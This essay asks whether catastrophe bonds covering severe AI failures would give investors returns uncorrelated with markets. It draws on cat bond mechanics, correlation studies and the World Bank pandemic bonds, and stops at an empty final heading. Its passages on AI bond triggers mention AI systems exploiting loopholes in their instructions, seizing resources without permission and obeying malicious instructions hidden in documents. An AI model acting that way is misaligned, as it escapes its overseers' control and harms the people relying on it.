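# Does AI catastrophe risk suit catastrophe bond investors who want uncorrelated returns?

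## What does a catastrophe bond investor buy, and what would an AI bond cover?

A catastrophe bond, or cat bond, pays investors more than safe assets do, but they lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers have used cat bonds since the 1990s to pass on the cost of the worst hurricanes and earthquakes. Cat bonds are a type of insurance-linked security (ILS), a class of investments whose returns depend on insured events rather than on company profits or interest rates. Pension funds and endowments value them mostly for this reason. A hurricane is no more likely in a recession than in a boom, so an investor who holds both shares and cat bonds should seldom lose heavily on both at once.

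In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed using catastrophe bonds to cover severe failures of AI systems. An AI bond would set money aside before the damage happened. It is unclear whether the usual buyers of catastrophe bonds would want one, because an AI failure might coincide with a fall in the markets, a combination those buyers are trying to avoid.

### One bond from sale to repayment

A catastrophe bond might raise $100 million and run for three years. The sponsor is the party that pays for the protection and receives the money after a disaster. It is usually an insurer, such as one covering thousands of houses along the Florida coast, or a reinsurer, which insures insurers. The sponsor arranges for a separate legal vehicle to sell the bond. Investors pay the $100 million to the vehicle, which puts this money, called the collateral, into safe assets such as short-term government debt.

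A company that sells an ordinary corporate bond spends the money and may later be unable to repay it. But the sponsor of a cat bond cannot touch the principal unless the disaster happens, so its bankruptcy would not by itself wipe out the investors. The sponsor also doesn't have to rely on investors to pay after a disaster, because they paid when they bought the bond.

Investors earn income from two sources. The collateral earns the return on safe assets, say 4%, or $4 million a year. The sponsor also pays investors a yearly amount above that return, called the spread, which serves as an insurance premium. Here the spread is 8%, or $8 million a year.

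The contract also contains a trigger, the condition that releases the collateral to the sponsor. If the trigger is not met within three years, investors earn $36 million and get their $100 million back. If a hurricane meets it in full at the end of the second year, the vehicle pays the $100 million to the sponsor, and investors keep the $24 million they have earned, for a net loss of $76 million. A lesser storm might release only part of the collateral, such as $40 million, and leave $60 million for the investors. Sometimes claims are still unsettled when the bond reaches its end date, and the vehicle holds back principal until it is clear how much the sponsor is owed. Investors call this trapped collateral, and they dislike it even when they eventually get the money back, because they cannot use it in the meantime.

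Investors rely on an outside firm, called a modelling agent, to estimate how likely they are to lose money. For a hurricane bond, the firm simulates many thousands of possible storm seasons and works out what investors would lose in each. The average share of principal lost in a year is the expected loss, here 2%, or $2 million. Bonds with the same expected loss can carry different risks. For example, a 2% yearly chance of losing everything and a 4% yearly chance of losing half both give an expected loss of 2%. In the first case, investors have a little under a 6% chance of losing everything at some point in the three years.

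The multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss. It is 4 for this bond, because investors receive $8 million a year for bearing an average loss of $2 million. The multiple is also a rough margin for error, because investors would still, on average, match the return on the safe assets if the true risk were four times the modelling agent's estimate.

A multiple of 4 is high by 2026 standards. Bonds sold in the second quarter had an average multiple of 2.29 and an average spread of 6.63%, according to the *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) from Artemis, the trade publication that tracks the market. In the same quarter of 2023, the average multiple was 4.82.

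### Who sells and who buys

The catastrophe bond market has grown quickly. In late November 2026, Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* listed $67.6 billion of outstanding bonds and $22 billion of new bonds sold that year. The broker Aon's count for the end of June was slightly lower than Artemis', at $63.4 billion compared with $65.6 billion.

Aon's *ILS Becomes ‘Foundational Reinsurance Capital’ as Sector Reaches New Heights* (2026) also reports a record 78 sponsors over the twelve months to June. Insurers made up 65%, reinsurers 17%, governments 16%, and corporate entities only 1.5%. North American perils accounted for 90.1% of the bonds sold. An AI developer that sponsored a bond would therefore be unusual, both as a company from outside insurance and as the source of a risk unrelated to American weather or earthquakes.

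Most institutions buy catastrophe bonds through specialist funds whose managers know catastrophe models. Evans (2026), in *UCITS catastrophe bond funds keep growing, near $21.8bn combined AUM after September*, puts the combined assets of funds in UCITS form, the European Union's regulated format for investment funds, at about $21.8 billion. That is about a third of the whole market. According to the fund research firm Morningstar, the ten largest cat bond and ILS funds hold 75% of the sector's assets. The institutions that invest in these funds make small allocations, around 1% to 3% of their portfolios in the experience that CFA Institute (2025) reports. Hedge funds have also entered the market. Bloomberg's *Surge in Hedge Fund Money Transforms an Old Insurance Market* (2026) cites Aon data showing that investors' allocations to cat bonds and other ILS rose 18% in 2025, to $136 billion.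 So there is plenty of money, but a fairly small number of managers would decide whether an AI bond found buyers.

### Two designs for an AI bond

In January 2026, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, should sponsor cat bonds. Weil is a law professor. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he would benefit from such a market.

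Reti and Weil's bond would cover large-scale harms for which a developer might be liable, such as a cyberattack run by an AI system that badly damages a power grid, or a break-in that ends in stolen data and ransomware. The developer would pay investors every year, at a rate that moved with an audited index of its safety practices. After a disaster, the collateral would fund the payouts. Reti and Weil argue that developers already have a reason to buy cover because they face lawsuits, including those that seven families filed in November 2025 over chatbots' alleged role in psychosis and suicide. They add that regulators could make cover a condition of a licence, much as they impose liability requirements on nuclear plants and offshore drilling.

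Reti and Weil imagine five big developers each paying about $10 million a year, which at the prices they expect would support collateral of $350 million to $500 million. The upper figure works out to $100 million per developer, the size of the example bond. That is twice the $50 million policy from AIUC, a specialist AI insurer, that appears in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what insurers publicly say they cover. The full $500 million is less than 1% of the cat bond market, which could easily absorb it if investors liked the risk. But Reti and Weil turn to the capital markets partly because an AI catastrophe could exceed the resources of any single insurer, and a catastrophe that large would quickly exhaust $500 million. They hope the AI bond market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

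The other main proposal, the AI risk bond, comes from academic research. It instead covers "rogue behaviour" by systems in use today, which its designers define as a documented departure from a system's stated objectives or safety policies that leads to harmful or seriously misleading results. For example, a system might exploit a loophole in its instructions, or keep giving confident wrong answers where accuracy matters. Each developer would define its own payout event and threshold before selling the bond, because nobody can foresee every way in which an AI system will misbehave and any official list would soon be out of date. Accredited auditors would assess both the developer's risk management and its definition, so that investors would not have to be experts themselves. As in the other design, the developer would pay for the cover and investors could lose their principal, which would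 go from escrow to the victims.

The designers expect investors to demand a higher yield, or stay away, if a developer writes a trigger that is too lenient, too narrow or too vague. This seems right for triggers that are vague or too easy to meet, but doubtful for narrow ones. A trigger so narrow that the bond almost never pays out is bad for victims but good for investors, who would collect the spread each year with little risk to their principal. An auditor might object to such a trigger, but investors who mainly want their principal back would have no reason to.

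### Three sizes of failure

"AI catastrophe" can mean very different events, and a bond could answer only some of them.

Sometimes the loss stays with one developer. For example, a court might order a company to pay heavy damages for something its system did, while its competitors and most of its customers continue as before. Both proposals fit this case best, because in each one developers pay for protection against the failures of their own systems.

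A failure could also hit many firms at once. A few companies supply the general-purpose models on which thousands of other businesses depend. If an update makes such a model invent facts when asked a certain kind of question, or a regulator suddenly takes it off the market, every business that uses it has a problem on the same day. Leung and colleagues regard this as the one new difficulty that AI poses for insurance. Insurers normally rely on their customers' losses being independent, and these losses would be linked. Hurricanes also hit many customers at once, but a hurricane is an external event whose severity can be measured by wind speed, whereas a faulty model has no obvious scale of severity. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, whose remarks the survey cites, thinks an insurer could absorb a very large AI loss at one client and still be unable to price a supplier's mistake that affected all its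 clients.

An insurer or reinsurer with policies spread across the affected businesses would be the natural sponsor for this second kind of event, and insurers and reinsurers already sponsor most cat bonds. None of the 26 insurance products and exclusions in the survey covers losses that pile up across insurers' customers like this. The need for outside capital is probably greatest here, yet both proposals start with the developer rather than an insurer.

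One reader of Reti and Weil's article objected that in the disasters people really fear "there will be no courts, no measurement, no industry." The objection is correct about payouts, because a bond needs someone to hold the collateral, someone to rule on the trigger and a currency worth being paid in. But it makes little difference to investors, who have no reason to charge extra for the risk of losing their principal in a disaster that makes money useless anyway. Reti and Weil argue that their bond would make extinction-level events less likely, because developers would take more care in order to pay less. That may be so, but the cover itself would be worthless if such an event happened.

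The relevant risk for a buyer is therefore an AI failure large enough to trigger a bond but small enough that courts and markets still work. It could start with one developer or spread across thousands of firms.

### No AI bond so far

Any such bond would need a trigger that both sides accept. Most cat bonds (80.9%, according to Aon) use an indemnity trigger, which depends on the sponsor's own losses. Another 16.5% depend on losses across the insurance industry, and 2.4% are parametric, paying when a measurement such as wind speed passes a set level. Reti and Weil sketch an AI version of each. An indemnity trigger based on court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow, and could trap investors' collateral for years. A trigger based on AI-related losses across the industry would avoid arguments over which company was to blame, but it would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.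 A parametric trigger, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some threshold without permission, would be quick, but someone would have to decide which measurable events amount to a catastrophe. Reti and Weil suggest a mixture, in which a technical event moves the money into escrow and a court later confirms who is liable.

Leung and colleagues surveyed the market in May 2026 and found that cat bonds for AI had not yet developed. Of six ways to handle a failure that hits many firms, they expect cat bonds to arrive fifth, ahead only of a government backstop. They attribute the absence of AI cat bonds to the lack of an accepted parametric trigger, since an outage at a model provider or the withdrawal of a model may bear little relation to insured firms' losses. This explanation looks incomplete, because few cat bonds of any kind are parametric. An insurer could in principle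 sponsor an AI bond tied to its own losses, but it would need a body of AI policies and some history of claims on them, which is also missing. Leung and colleagues report that two of the specialist AI insurers had been selling cover for less than two policy years, and that none of the AI insurance products they examined had the kind of published loss records investors would want.

Nobody appears to have issued an AI bond since. The perils that Artemis lists for the first half of 2026 include cyber, terrorism and healthcare, but not AI. In a September interview, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Artemis, 2026), Brittany Baker of the cyber modelling firm CyberCube described AI as a future opportunity. The only cyber cat bond of the year up to then covered cloud outages. Later that month, Willard (2026) reported in *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires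 right fund structures* that Luca Albertini, of the investment manager Leadenhall, thinks putting ILS money into these risks depends on having suitable funds to hold them. None of the latest deals on Artemis' front page in late November was recognisably an AI bond.

A private deal could still have escaped notice. Artemis's second-quarter report listed a $67.5 million bond for the insurer AXA XL as covering unknown property risks. *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond is the first ever to cover US terrorism risk* (Evans, 2026) did not reveal what the bond was for until July. The bond is also a small piece of evidence for the AI proposals, since it shows that investors will sometimes take on a man-made risk that no cat bond has covered before.

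## How independent of financial markets have catastrophe bonds been?

In ordinary times, catastrophe bonds have moved almost independently of shares. In the two worst market crises since 2002, their prices fell by a little under 2% in the worst month, while American shares fell by 17% in one crisis and 12% in the other. But nearly all of this evidence comes from bonds that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A pandemic can bring down markets by itself, and some investors in the World Bank's pandemic bonds lost all their principal in the same spring that Covid-19 made shares fall sharply.

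### Why hurricanes and share prices should be unrelated

The economy doesn't affect the chance of a hurricane, which depends on sea temperatures and winds. A hurricane could affect the economy if it did enough damage to cause a recession or a crash, but even the worst natural disasters are small relative to the world's wealth. Tomunen (2019), in *Failure to Share Natural Disaster Risk*, puts the worst-case losses at hundreds of billions of dollars and the world's financial assets at hundreds of trillions. A $300 billion loss would be 0.1% of $300 trillion, and share prices often move by more than that in a day. Barrieu and Loubergé (2009), in *Hybrid cat bonds*, similarly describe natural catastrophes as idiosyncratic risks, which investors can diversify away by spreading their money around the world.

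Using 66 years of economic and disaster data from 13 developed countries, Tomunen found no sign that natural disasters systematically affected share returns, house prices, or growth in consumption or GDP. This does not rule out an effect, especially since the largest disasters are so rare. But the test is valuable because it uses data on the disasters themselves, which go back much further than cat bonds do.

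A natural disaster could also make cat bonds and shares fall together. Artemis has discussed a hypothetical Silicon Valley earthquake that causes $150 billion of losses. Some cat bonds would lose all their principal and others would fall in price, while shares in Apple, Google and neighbouring companies would drop sharply. This is an example of tail dependence, the tendency of two investments to suffer extreme losses together even if their returns are unrelated in ordinary times. An investor could hold California earthquake bonds for decades without seeing any sign of it.

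### What the correlations show

A correlation of 1 means that two investments always move in step, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no consistent linear relationship. Cummins and Weiss (2009), in *Convergence of Insurance and Financial Markets*, compared cat bonds' correlations before and during the financial crisis. Carayannopoulos and Perez (2015), in *Diversification through Catastrophe Bonds*, made the same comparison with weekly data and added the years after the crisis. Both studies used cat bond indices from the reinsurer Swiss Re.

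Two calculations cover longer periods. CFA Institute published one in 2021, based on the Eurekahedge ILS Advisers Index, which tracks what funds earn after fees. The index may overstate the funds' returns, because managers can import their past results and tend to do so when those results are good. The most recent figures come from Neuberger Berman's *Catastrophe Bonds* and run to March 2026. Neuberger Berman is an investment manager that recommends the bonds, but its figures are close to the others.

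| Source | Period | Correlation with shares | Correlation with corporate bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carayannopoulos and Perez | January 2002 to November 2007 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Cummins and Weiss | July 2007 to January 2009 | 0.305 | 0.465 |
| Carayannopoulos and Perez | December 2007 to May 2009 | 0.252 | 0.475 |
| Carayannopoulos and Perez | June 2009 to October 2013 | 0.058 | 0.092 |
| CFA Institute | 2005 to 2021 | 0.2 | 0.1 (US bonds in general) |
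| Neuberger Berman | February 2002 to March 2026 | 0.26 or less | 0.26 or less |

Cat bonds had almost no correlation with shares or corporate bonds before the crisis but were clearly correlated with both during it. Even then the link was fairly loose, with shares accounting for about 6% of the variation in cat bond returns and corporate bonds for about 23% (these figures are the squared correlations). After the crisis, the correlations were again too small to distinguish from zero.

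Carayannopoulos and Perez also let the correlation with shares change from week to week. It stayed close to zero until the end of August 2008, nine months into the recession, so falling share prices alone had not brought cat bonds down. It began to rise in September, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, reached 0.34 in January 2010 and returned to normal by the start of 2011. Natural disasters also raised it, but by less and for a shorter time. Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which caused the largest insured losses of the period, had a much smaller effect than the financial crisis.

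Correlation measures how consistently two prices move together, but investors also care how far they move. Analysts measure this with beta, the average percentage change in one investment when the market changes by 1%. The highest beta that Carayannopoulos and Perez estimated for cat bonds was 0.014. At that level, a 10% fall in shares would go with a 0.14% fall in cat bonds. The beta of corporate bonds peaked at 0.13, about nine times as high. Carayannopoulos and Perez conclude that cat bonds are not the "zero-beta" investments that sellers often describe, but are still better than the alternatives at spreading risk.

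Prices in the market where investors trade existing catastrophe bonds also show a link to financial markets. In *The Impact of the Financial Crisis and Natural Catastrophes on CAT Bonds*, Gürtler, Hibbeln and Winkelvos (2016) found that the premiums buyers demanded between 2002 and 2012 rose when the extra yield on corporate bonds rose, and that this link grew stronger during the crisis. Buyers wanted more for bearing hurricane risk even though hurricanes had become no more likely.

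In *The role of catastrophe bonds in an international multi-asset portfolio*, Drobetz, Schröder and Tegtmeier (2020) tested whether cat bonds serve as a diversifier, a hedge or a safe haven. A diversifier moves only loosely with an investor's other holdings, a hedge tends to offset their losses, and a safe haven holds its value when they fall furthest. They found that cat bonds were an effective diversifier but a poor hedge. Cat bonds were also a strong safe haven from extreme falls in shares, but only in the years after the financial crisis.

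Feng and Zeng extended the analysis to 2022 in *The Covid-19 pandemic and the portfolio diversification effect of catastrophe bonds*. They again found that cat bonds were a diversifier throughout, and also a safe haven for share investors after the Covid-19 outbreak. Cat bonds trade less often than shares, so their quoted prices may lag behind events and make them look more independent than they are. Feng and Zeng corrected for this and got the same result.

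Cat bonds have also avoided losses in more recent market turmoil. In March 2026, after war broke out in the Middle East, the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by 5.0% and risky corporate bonds by 1.2%, while Swiss Re's cat bond index rose by 0.8%, according to Neuberger Berman. Cat bonds had no losing month when American tariffs unsettled markets in 2025.

Cat bonds' worst result in these comparisons came in 2022, when their index fell by 9.0% in a month. The S&P 500 fell by 9.2% in its worst month that year. Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September, when rising interest rates were already pushing down shares and bonds. The two causes were unrelated, but an investor who held both cat bonds and shares lost money on both. Such coincidences are uncommon when assets are independent, but no investment can rule them out.

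### Autumn 2008 and March 2020

A cat bond investor can lose money in a market crisis in two ways. The bond's price may fall because other investors are selling, but anyone who can hold the bond until it matures still gets the full principal back. The event that triggers the bond may also happen during the crisis, and then the investor loses the principal. Losses in autumn 2008 and March 2020 came mostly from price falls caused by selling.

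Lehman Brothers guaranteed the returns on the collateral of four cat bonds, and when it failed in September 2008, the prices of those bonds collapsed. The collapse came from how the vehicles held their collateral rather than from any link between hurricanes and financial markets, but it unsettled the whole cat bond market. Owners rushed to sell the affected bonds when there were few buyers for any asset, and sponsors issued no new cat bonds in the last quarter of the year. Hurricane Ike also struck that September, which makes the causes hard to separate. Carayannopoulos and Perez argue that Ike alone cannot explain why the correlation between cat bonds and financial markets stayed high for more than two years, since far costlier disasters had brief effects.

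Hedge funds largely left the market during the 2008 financial crisis. Specialist cat bond funds bought what they were selling, often at a discount, according to Artemis' *Cat bond liquidity evident, as trading rises on Covid-19 volatility*. Overall losses were modest. By Neuberger Berman's figures, cat bonds lost 1.8% in their worst month and took 10 months to return to their earlier peak, compared with 16.8% and 53 months for the S&P 500.

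Cat bond prices also fell in March 2020, though this time failed collateral was not a problem. Funds that invest in many kinds of assets suddenly needed cash to repay their investors. The prices of most assets they could sell had already collapsed, but cat bond prices had not, so the funds sold cat bonds. More than $2 billion of cat bonds were traded that month, according to Fortune (2020). The independence of cat bonds therefore contributed to the fall in their prices, because it made them one of the few assets worth selling.

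The specialists bought again when several large batches of bonds came up for sale in the week to 20 March 2020. Swiss Re's price index fell only 0.81% that week, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Cat bond prices limit Covid-19 fall to under 1%*. The decline reached 2.36% before the selling eased. In Neuberger Berman's monthly figures, which include the income investors received, it was 1.8%. Prices recovered within four months.

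Artemis' *Covid-19 cat bond sell-off drove ILS fund Index negative in March* reports that funds holding only cat bonds lost an average of 1.39% in March 2020, and none of them made money. Funds that also held private insurance contracts lost only 0.10%. These funds looked more independent of financial markets partly because the private contracts aren't traded, so no market was pricing them. Most managers left the contracts' stated value unchanged because no insured disaster had happened, but an owner who needed to sell them at the time might not have found a buyer at that value.

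Both episodes suggest that forced selling costs cat bond investors little as long as specialists have money to spend and believe the insured risk has not changed. In March 2020, buyers could be confident that the pandemic had not made Florida hurricanes more likely. If the crisis had also made the bonds more likely to be triggered, specialists would have had good reason not to buy, and prices could have fallen much further.

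### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

One small group of bonds faced that problem. Governments had been slow to raise money during the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014, so the World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, a fund for the poorest countries. In June 2017 it bought cover for the fund from investors by selling $320 million of bonds and arranging another $105 million of cover through swaps, contracts that carry the same risk without a bond. Germany and Japan financed the premiums.

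The bonds came in two classes. The terms below are those the World Bank (2017) announced, and the modelled risks are from Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*. AIR Worldwide, which also models hurricanes, was the modelling agent.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $225 million | $95 million |
| Diseases covered | Pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, Lassa fever, two other fevers |
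| Modelled yearly chance of some loss | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Spread | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Multiple | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Most that a coronavirus could cost | 16.67% of principal | 100% of principal |

Investors earned slightly less than the spreads suggest. They received 6.5 percentage points above Libor, then the standard interest rate for lending between banks, on Class A and 11.1 points above it on Class B. The World Bank lists both figures, and Artemis' *World Bank adds $105m of pandemic swaps* (2017) explains the one for Class A.

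The World Bank first aimed to sell about $100 million of pandemic bonds, at spreads of 7.25% to 8% for Class A and 12.25% to 13% for Class B. Demand was so strong that it sold more than three times as much at lower spreads. The chief executive of Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker that helped with the sale, described pandemics as a "non-correlating class of risk". Specialist cat bond investors bought 61.7% of Class A. Pension funds, which typically own a lot of shares, were the largest buyers of the riskier Class B, with 42.1%.

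Before a coronavirus could trigger the bonds, it had to meet several conditions, which the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) sets out:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- At least 250 people had died in countries that borrow from the World Bank.
- More than one country had suffered at least 20 deaths.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- Cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially, by AIR's calculation.

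The first threat to investors was an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. By June 2019 it had killed almost 1,400 people, enough for Class B investors to lose 60% of their principal if the outbreak had also met the conditions on spread and growth, which it never did. The outbreak did not disturb the world's stock markets, so a payout would have been the kind of loss that cat bond investors expect to bear.

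Covid-19, however, pushed down the prices of pandemic bonds and world shares in the same weeks. In the last week of February 2020, buyers were offering 45 to 55 cents for each dollar of Class B, and by 2 March some price sheets showed bids as low as 5 cents. Bids for Class A fell to between 75 and 80 cents, although its owners could lose no more than about 17 cents per dollar to a coronavirus. In the worst month of the Covid-19 crisis, the S&P 500 fell 12.4% and shares outside the United States fell 13.4%.

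In early April, AIR reported that cases in the borrowing countries were not yet growing exponentially, so the trigger was not met. In its next report, AIR found that they had been growing exponentially since 31 March, which met the trigger. According to Artemis' *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m*, Class B lost its entire $95 million and Class A lost $37.5 million. The swaps provided the other $63.34 million of the payout. Before the loss, Class B investors had earned about 30 cents above Libor on each dollar invested over almost three years.

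The World Bank divided the money among 64 countries and had transferred all of it by the end of September. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, so the cover was worth buying. The World Bank nevertheless let the cover lapse when the bonds matured in July 2020.

The $132.5 million that bondholders lost barely shows in studies of the cat bond market. It was about 0.6% of the market, which Institutional Investor's *Investors Are Counting on This Hedge They Might Be Disappointed* put at $23 billion in mid-2017. Researchers could therefore correctly conclude that cat bonds as a group were a safe haven in spring 2020, even though Class B added to the losses of investors who also owned shares.

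A catastrophe bond can lose all its value without its holders' other investments falling at the same time. Holders of a $150 million World Bank bond for Jamaica lost everything when Hurricane Melissa struck the island in 2025. But the hurricane did not harm the global economy, and the cat bond index returned 9.89% over the first ten months of that year, according to CFA Institute. A diversified investor would hardly have noticed the loss. The pandemic bonds were also a total loss, but their holders' other investments were losing value at the same time.

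### Why a steady record can mislead

A hypothetical hurricane bond and "crash bond" each have a 2% yearly chance of losing everything. The hurricane bond's losses are unrelated to share prices, while the crash bond loses money only in years when shares fall by 40%. Each bond has about an 82% chance of going ten years without a loss (0.98 to the power of 10). After such a decade, both bonds would have paid a steady income and shown no correlation with shares, so an investor could not tell them apart with any statistical test on their returns.

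A very long record would reveal the difference, but the correlation would still understate how badly the crash bond does in a crash. Suppose shares return 8% on average in all other years, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 16 percentage points. The crash bond's long-run correlation with shares is then about 0.39. That is lower than the 0.475 between cat bonds and corporate bonds in the financial crisis, when the typical cat bond fell only slightly in price. Yet whenever the crash bond loses money, it loses everything, and it does so during a crash. The correlation can be lower because it depends on how often losses coincide as well as how large they are, and the crash bond's losses coincide with those on shares only once in fifty years.

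Volatility, or how much returns vary from month to month, can mislead in the same way. Cat bonds made money in nearly 90% of months from 2002 to 2025, and their volatility since 2002 has been about a quarter of the S&P 500's. They therefore look very safe on the usual measures of return for risk, which assume that returns follow a bell curve. Swedroe notes in *Revised Catastrophe Bonds Worth A Look* that cat bond returns don't fit this assumption. They have a longer tail of bad results than the other indices compared, because investors collect small, regular gains and occasionally suffer a large loss.

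Investors in natural catastrophe bonds can partly overcome these problems. The cat bond market as a whole has been through Katrina, the 2011 Japanese earthquake and tsunami, Ian and the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, so they can see what shares did when cat bonds took real losses. They also have the much longer history of the disasters themselves, and a good reason to expect independence. Tomunen tested whether the returns on these bonds could reflect investors' fear of a rare disaster, absent from the data, that would disrupt the whole economy, but this fear did not explain the prices.

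None of this evidence applies to a different peril. AIR estimated that Class B of the pandemic bonds had about a 74% chance of getting through three years without a loss. If Covid-19 had appeared a year later, the bonds would have matured in July 2020 with every payment made, and a researcher would have found no link between their returns and the stock market. Past returns could not have revealed the danger in 2017, but anyone who considered what a pandemic would do to the economy could have seen it.

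## Would a severe AI failure coincide with a market fall?

A severe AI failure would be much more likely than a hurricane to coincide with a market fall, although some failures large enough to trigger a bond would barely move share prices. The most important factor is whether the event changes what investors expect companies to earn in later years. A hurricane seldom does, but an AI failure could make investors doubt the future profits of some of the world's most valuable companies, even if it did less damage than an ordinary storm.

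Reti and Weil expect that an event severe enough to trigger an AI bond would also make AI shares fall sharply, so investors would lose their principal at a particularly bad time. This counts against their own proposal. The main contrary evidence comes from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, which found no sign that major cyber events had moved the American stock market. The two views are compatible, because a cyberattack can be very costly without changing anyone's opinion of what AI is worth.

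### How a failure could reach the markets

A share price depends on the profits investors expect a company to make over many years. A severe failure could lower those expectations for every AI developer at once, because investors would expect larger court damages, stricter rules and more cautious customers. Chip makers and cloud companies would suffer too, since AI developers are among their biggest customers.

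The effect on the whole market depends on these companies' share of it. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, warned that the risk of a sharp market fall had grown. It noted that the five largest companies in the S&P 500 made up close to 30% of the index, more than at any time in the previous 50 years. All five were technology companies, and most were spending heavily on AI. If those five lost 30% of their value and all other shares held steady, the index would fall by about 9%. If they became worthless, it would fall by about 30%. A 40% crash would therefore require the trouble to spread well beyond these five companies.

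AI shares can lose a great deal of value without anyone suffering any damage. On 27 January 2025, investors worried that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found a way to train good models with far fewer chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its value in a day, or almost $600 billion. That is about twice the damage from a $300 billion hurricane, yet the S&P 500 fell by 1.5%, a bad day but far from a crash.

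The businesses that use AI could also all lose money at the same time, because they share suppliers. Currat, Perry and Yong (2026), in *Cyber insurance unpacked*, report that more than three quarters of companies rely on cloud services in most or all of their operations, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure. All three had a significant outage in 2025. The modelling firm CyberCube warns that the AI supply chain has similar weak points, from the makers of advanced chips to the developers of general-purpose models (reported in Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses. Introduces aggregation, correlation risks*). CyberCube thinks the danger depends on how businesses use AI. A company that drafts emails with a model can manage without it for a week, but one that relies on the model to make decisions and run operations might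 have to stop work.

A short stoppage would still have little effect on share prices. If a company's shares are worth 20 years of its profits, a month without profit costs shareholders one part in 240, or about 0.4%. To bring down the market, a failure would have to last much longer or lead investors to expect more failures. A model that gives wrong answers unnoticed could hurt share prices more than one that stops working, since its users might make bad decisions for months and then face claims from their own customers.

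Insurance specialists disagree about how likely such a shared failure is. In Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, members of Guy Carpenter's cyber team argue that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually worries catastrophe modellers, though they expect it to make cyber events more frequent and severe. A specialist quoted in Insurance Times is more worried, and expects many institutions to come to rely on the same few models and build them into important decisions without fully understanding them.

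A government could turn a limited failure into a much larger one by ordering companies to suspend their models. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany shut down several of its own reactors, although nothing had gone wrong at them. If a government suspended one AI model, its users could switch to other suppliers, but an order covering every model of similar ability would leave them without an alternative and stop the developers' income. Such an order would probably come within days or weeks of the failure, so the bond and the market would fall at nearly the same time.

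Officials have not yet done anything so drastic, but they have begun to treat AI models as a possible threat to the financial system. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, finance ministers called the model an "unknown unknown" for financial stability, and banking supervisors and intelligence agencies began coordinated reviews.

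Lenders could also lose money. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the technology companies, mostly as debt. Much of this money pays for data centres, whose owners count on rent from AI companies to repay their loans. If a failure cut demand for AI, some tenants would stop paying or decline to renew their leases, and lenders would be left with specialised buildings and ageing chips. They might then lend less to other borrowers. The Bank warned that losses on such loans could add to the harm from a fall in share prices.

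This would take longer than a fall in AI shares, perhaps a year or more, but it matters to cat bond investors because most of them also own corporate bonds. During the 2008 crisis, cat bonds were more closely linked to corporate bonds than to shares, even though the insured disasters had no connection to the borrowers.

### When the crash comes first

A stock market crash could make an AI failure more likely, whereas it cannot cause a hurricane. After a crash, developers that depend on outside investors might run short of money, and could then cut the staff who test their models or release products early to bring in revenue. Their customers might save on wages by removing the people who check an AI system's work.

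A crash could also make a severe AI failure less likely, because with less money available, developers would train fewer powerful models and businesses would adopt new systems more slowly. Nobody has the data to say which effect would be stronger. Even if cost-cutting did make failures more likely, a failure might come two or three years after the cuts, when share prices had recovered. The investor would then suffer the two losses in different years, which is easier to bear than both at once.

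A separate event, most obviously a war, could cause both the AI failure and the market fall. Currat and colleagues note that cyber operations are increasingly part of armed conflicts and may target critical infrastructure. CyberCube lists geopolitical restrictions as one of the things that could cut off the supply of chips or models. A government at war might use AI systems to attack power grids while investors were selling shares because of the war.

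An AI bond could exclude many attacks by states, as cyber insurers already do. This would spare investors a loss in wartime, but the sponsor would lose cover when it might need it most. The exclusion would also invite disputes, since governments seldom admit to cyberattacks and experts may take months to work out who was responsible.

### Failures that would leave the market alone

A failure at a single developer is the best case for an investor who wants uncorrelated returns. Suppose a court orders the developer to pay $500 million because its system helped criminals break into a hospital group. That would exhaust the $100 million of cover that Reti and Weil have in mind for each developer. Yet $500 million is only a fifth of what the American health insurer UnitedHealth expected to lose from a ransomware attack on one of its subsidiaries in 2024 ($2.5 billion).

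A large fall in one company's shares can have little effect on an index. If a developer makes up 5% of the market and loses a fifth of its value, the index falls by 1%. If its customers move to rival developers, the rivals' shares may rise and offset part of that loss. For an investor who owns the whole market, profits have then mostly moved from one holding to another.

This depends on customers believing that the rivals are safer. They would have good reason to switch if the developer had been careless with passwords, for example, but less reason if the failure came from a weakness that all current models share, such as a tendency to obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. The effect on other developers also depends on the legal reasoning, even if the damages are identical. A judgment based on one company's broken promise would have few consequences for others, while a ruling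 that developers must pay for whatever their systems do could lower the value of the entire industry.

The bond's trigger affects when investors lose their money. A parametric trigger would release the collateral soon after the failure, when any market fall would also happen. If the payout depended on a court awarding damages, it might take four years, by which time the market could have recovered. But the bond's price would drop as soon as buyers thought a payout likely, so an investor who needed to sell before the award would still take the loss during the crisis. The price of the World Bank's riskier pandemic bonds collapsed weeks before anyone confirmed that Covid-19 had met their trigger.

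### How shares responded to cyber events

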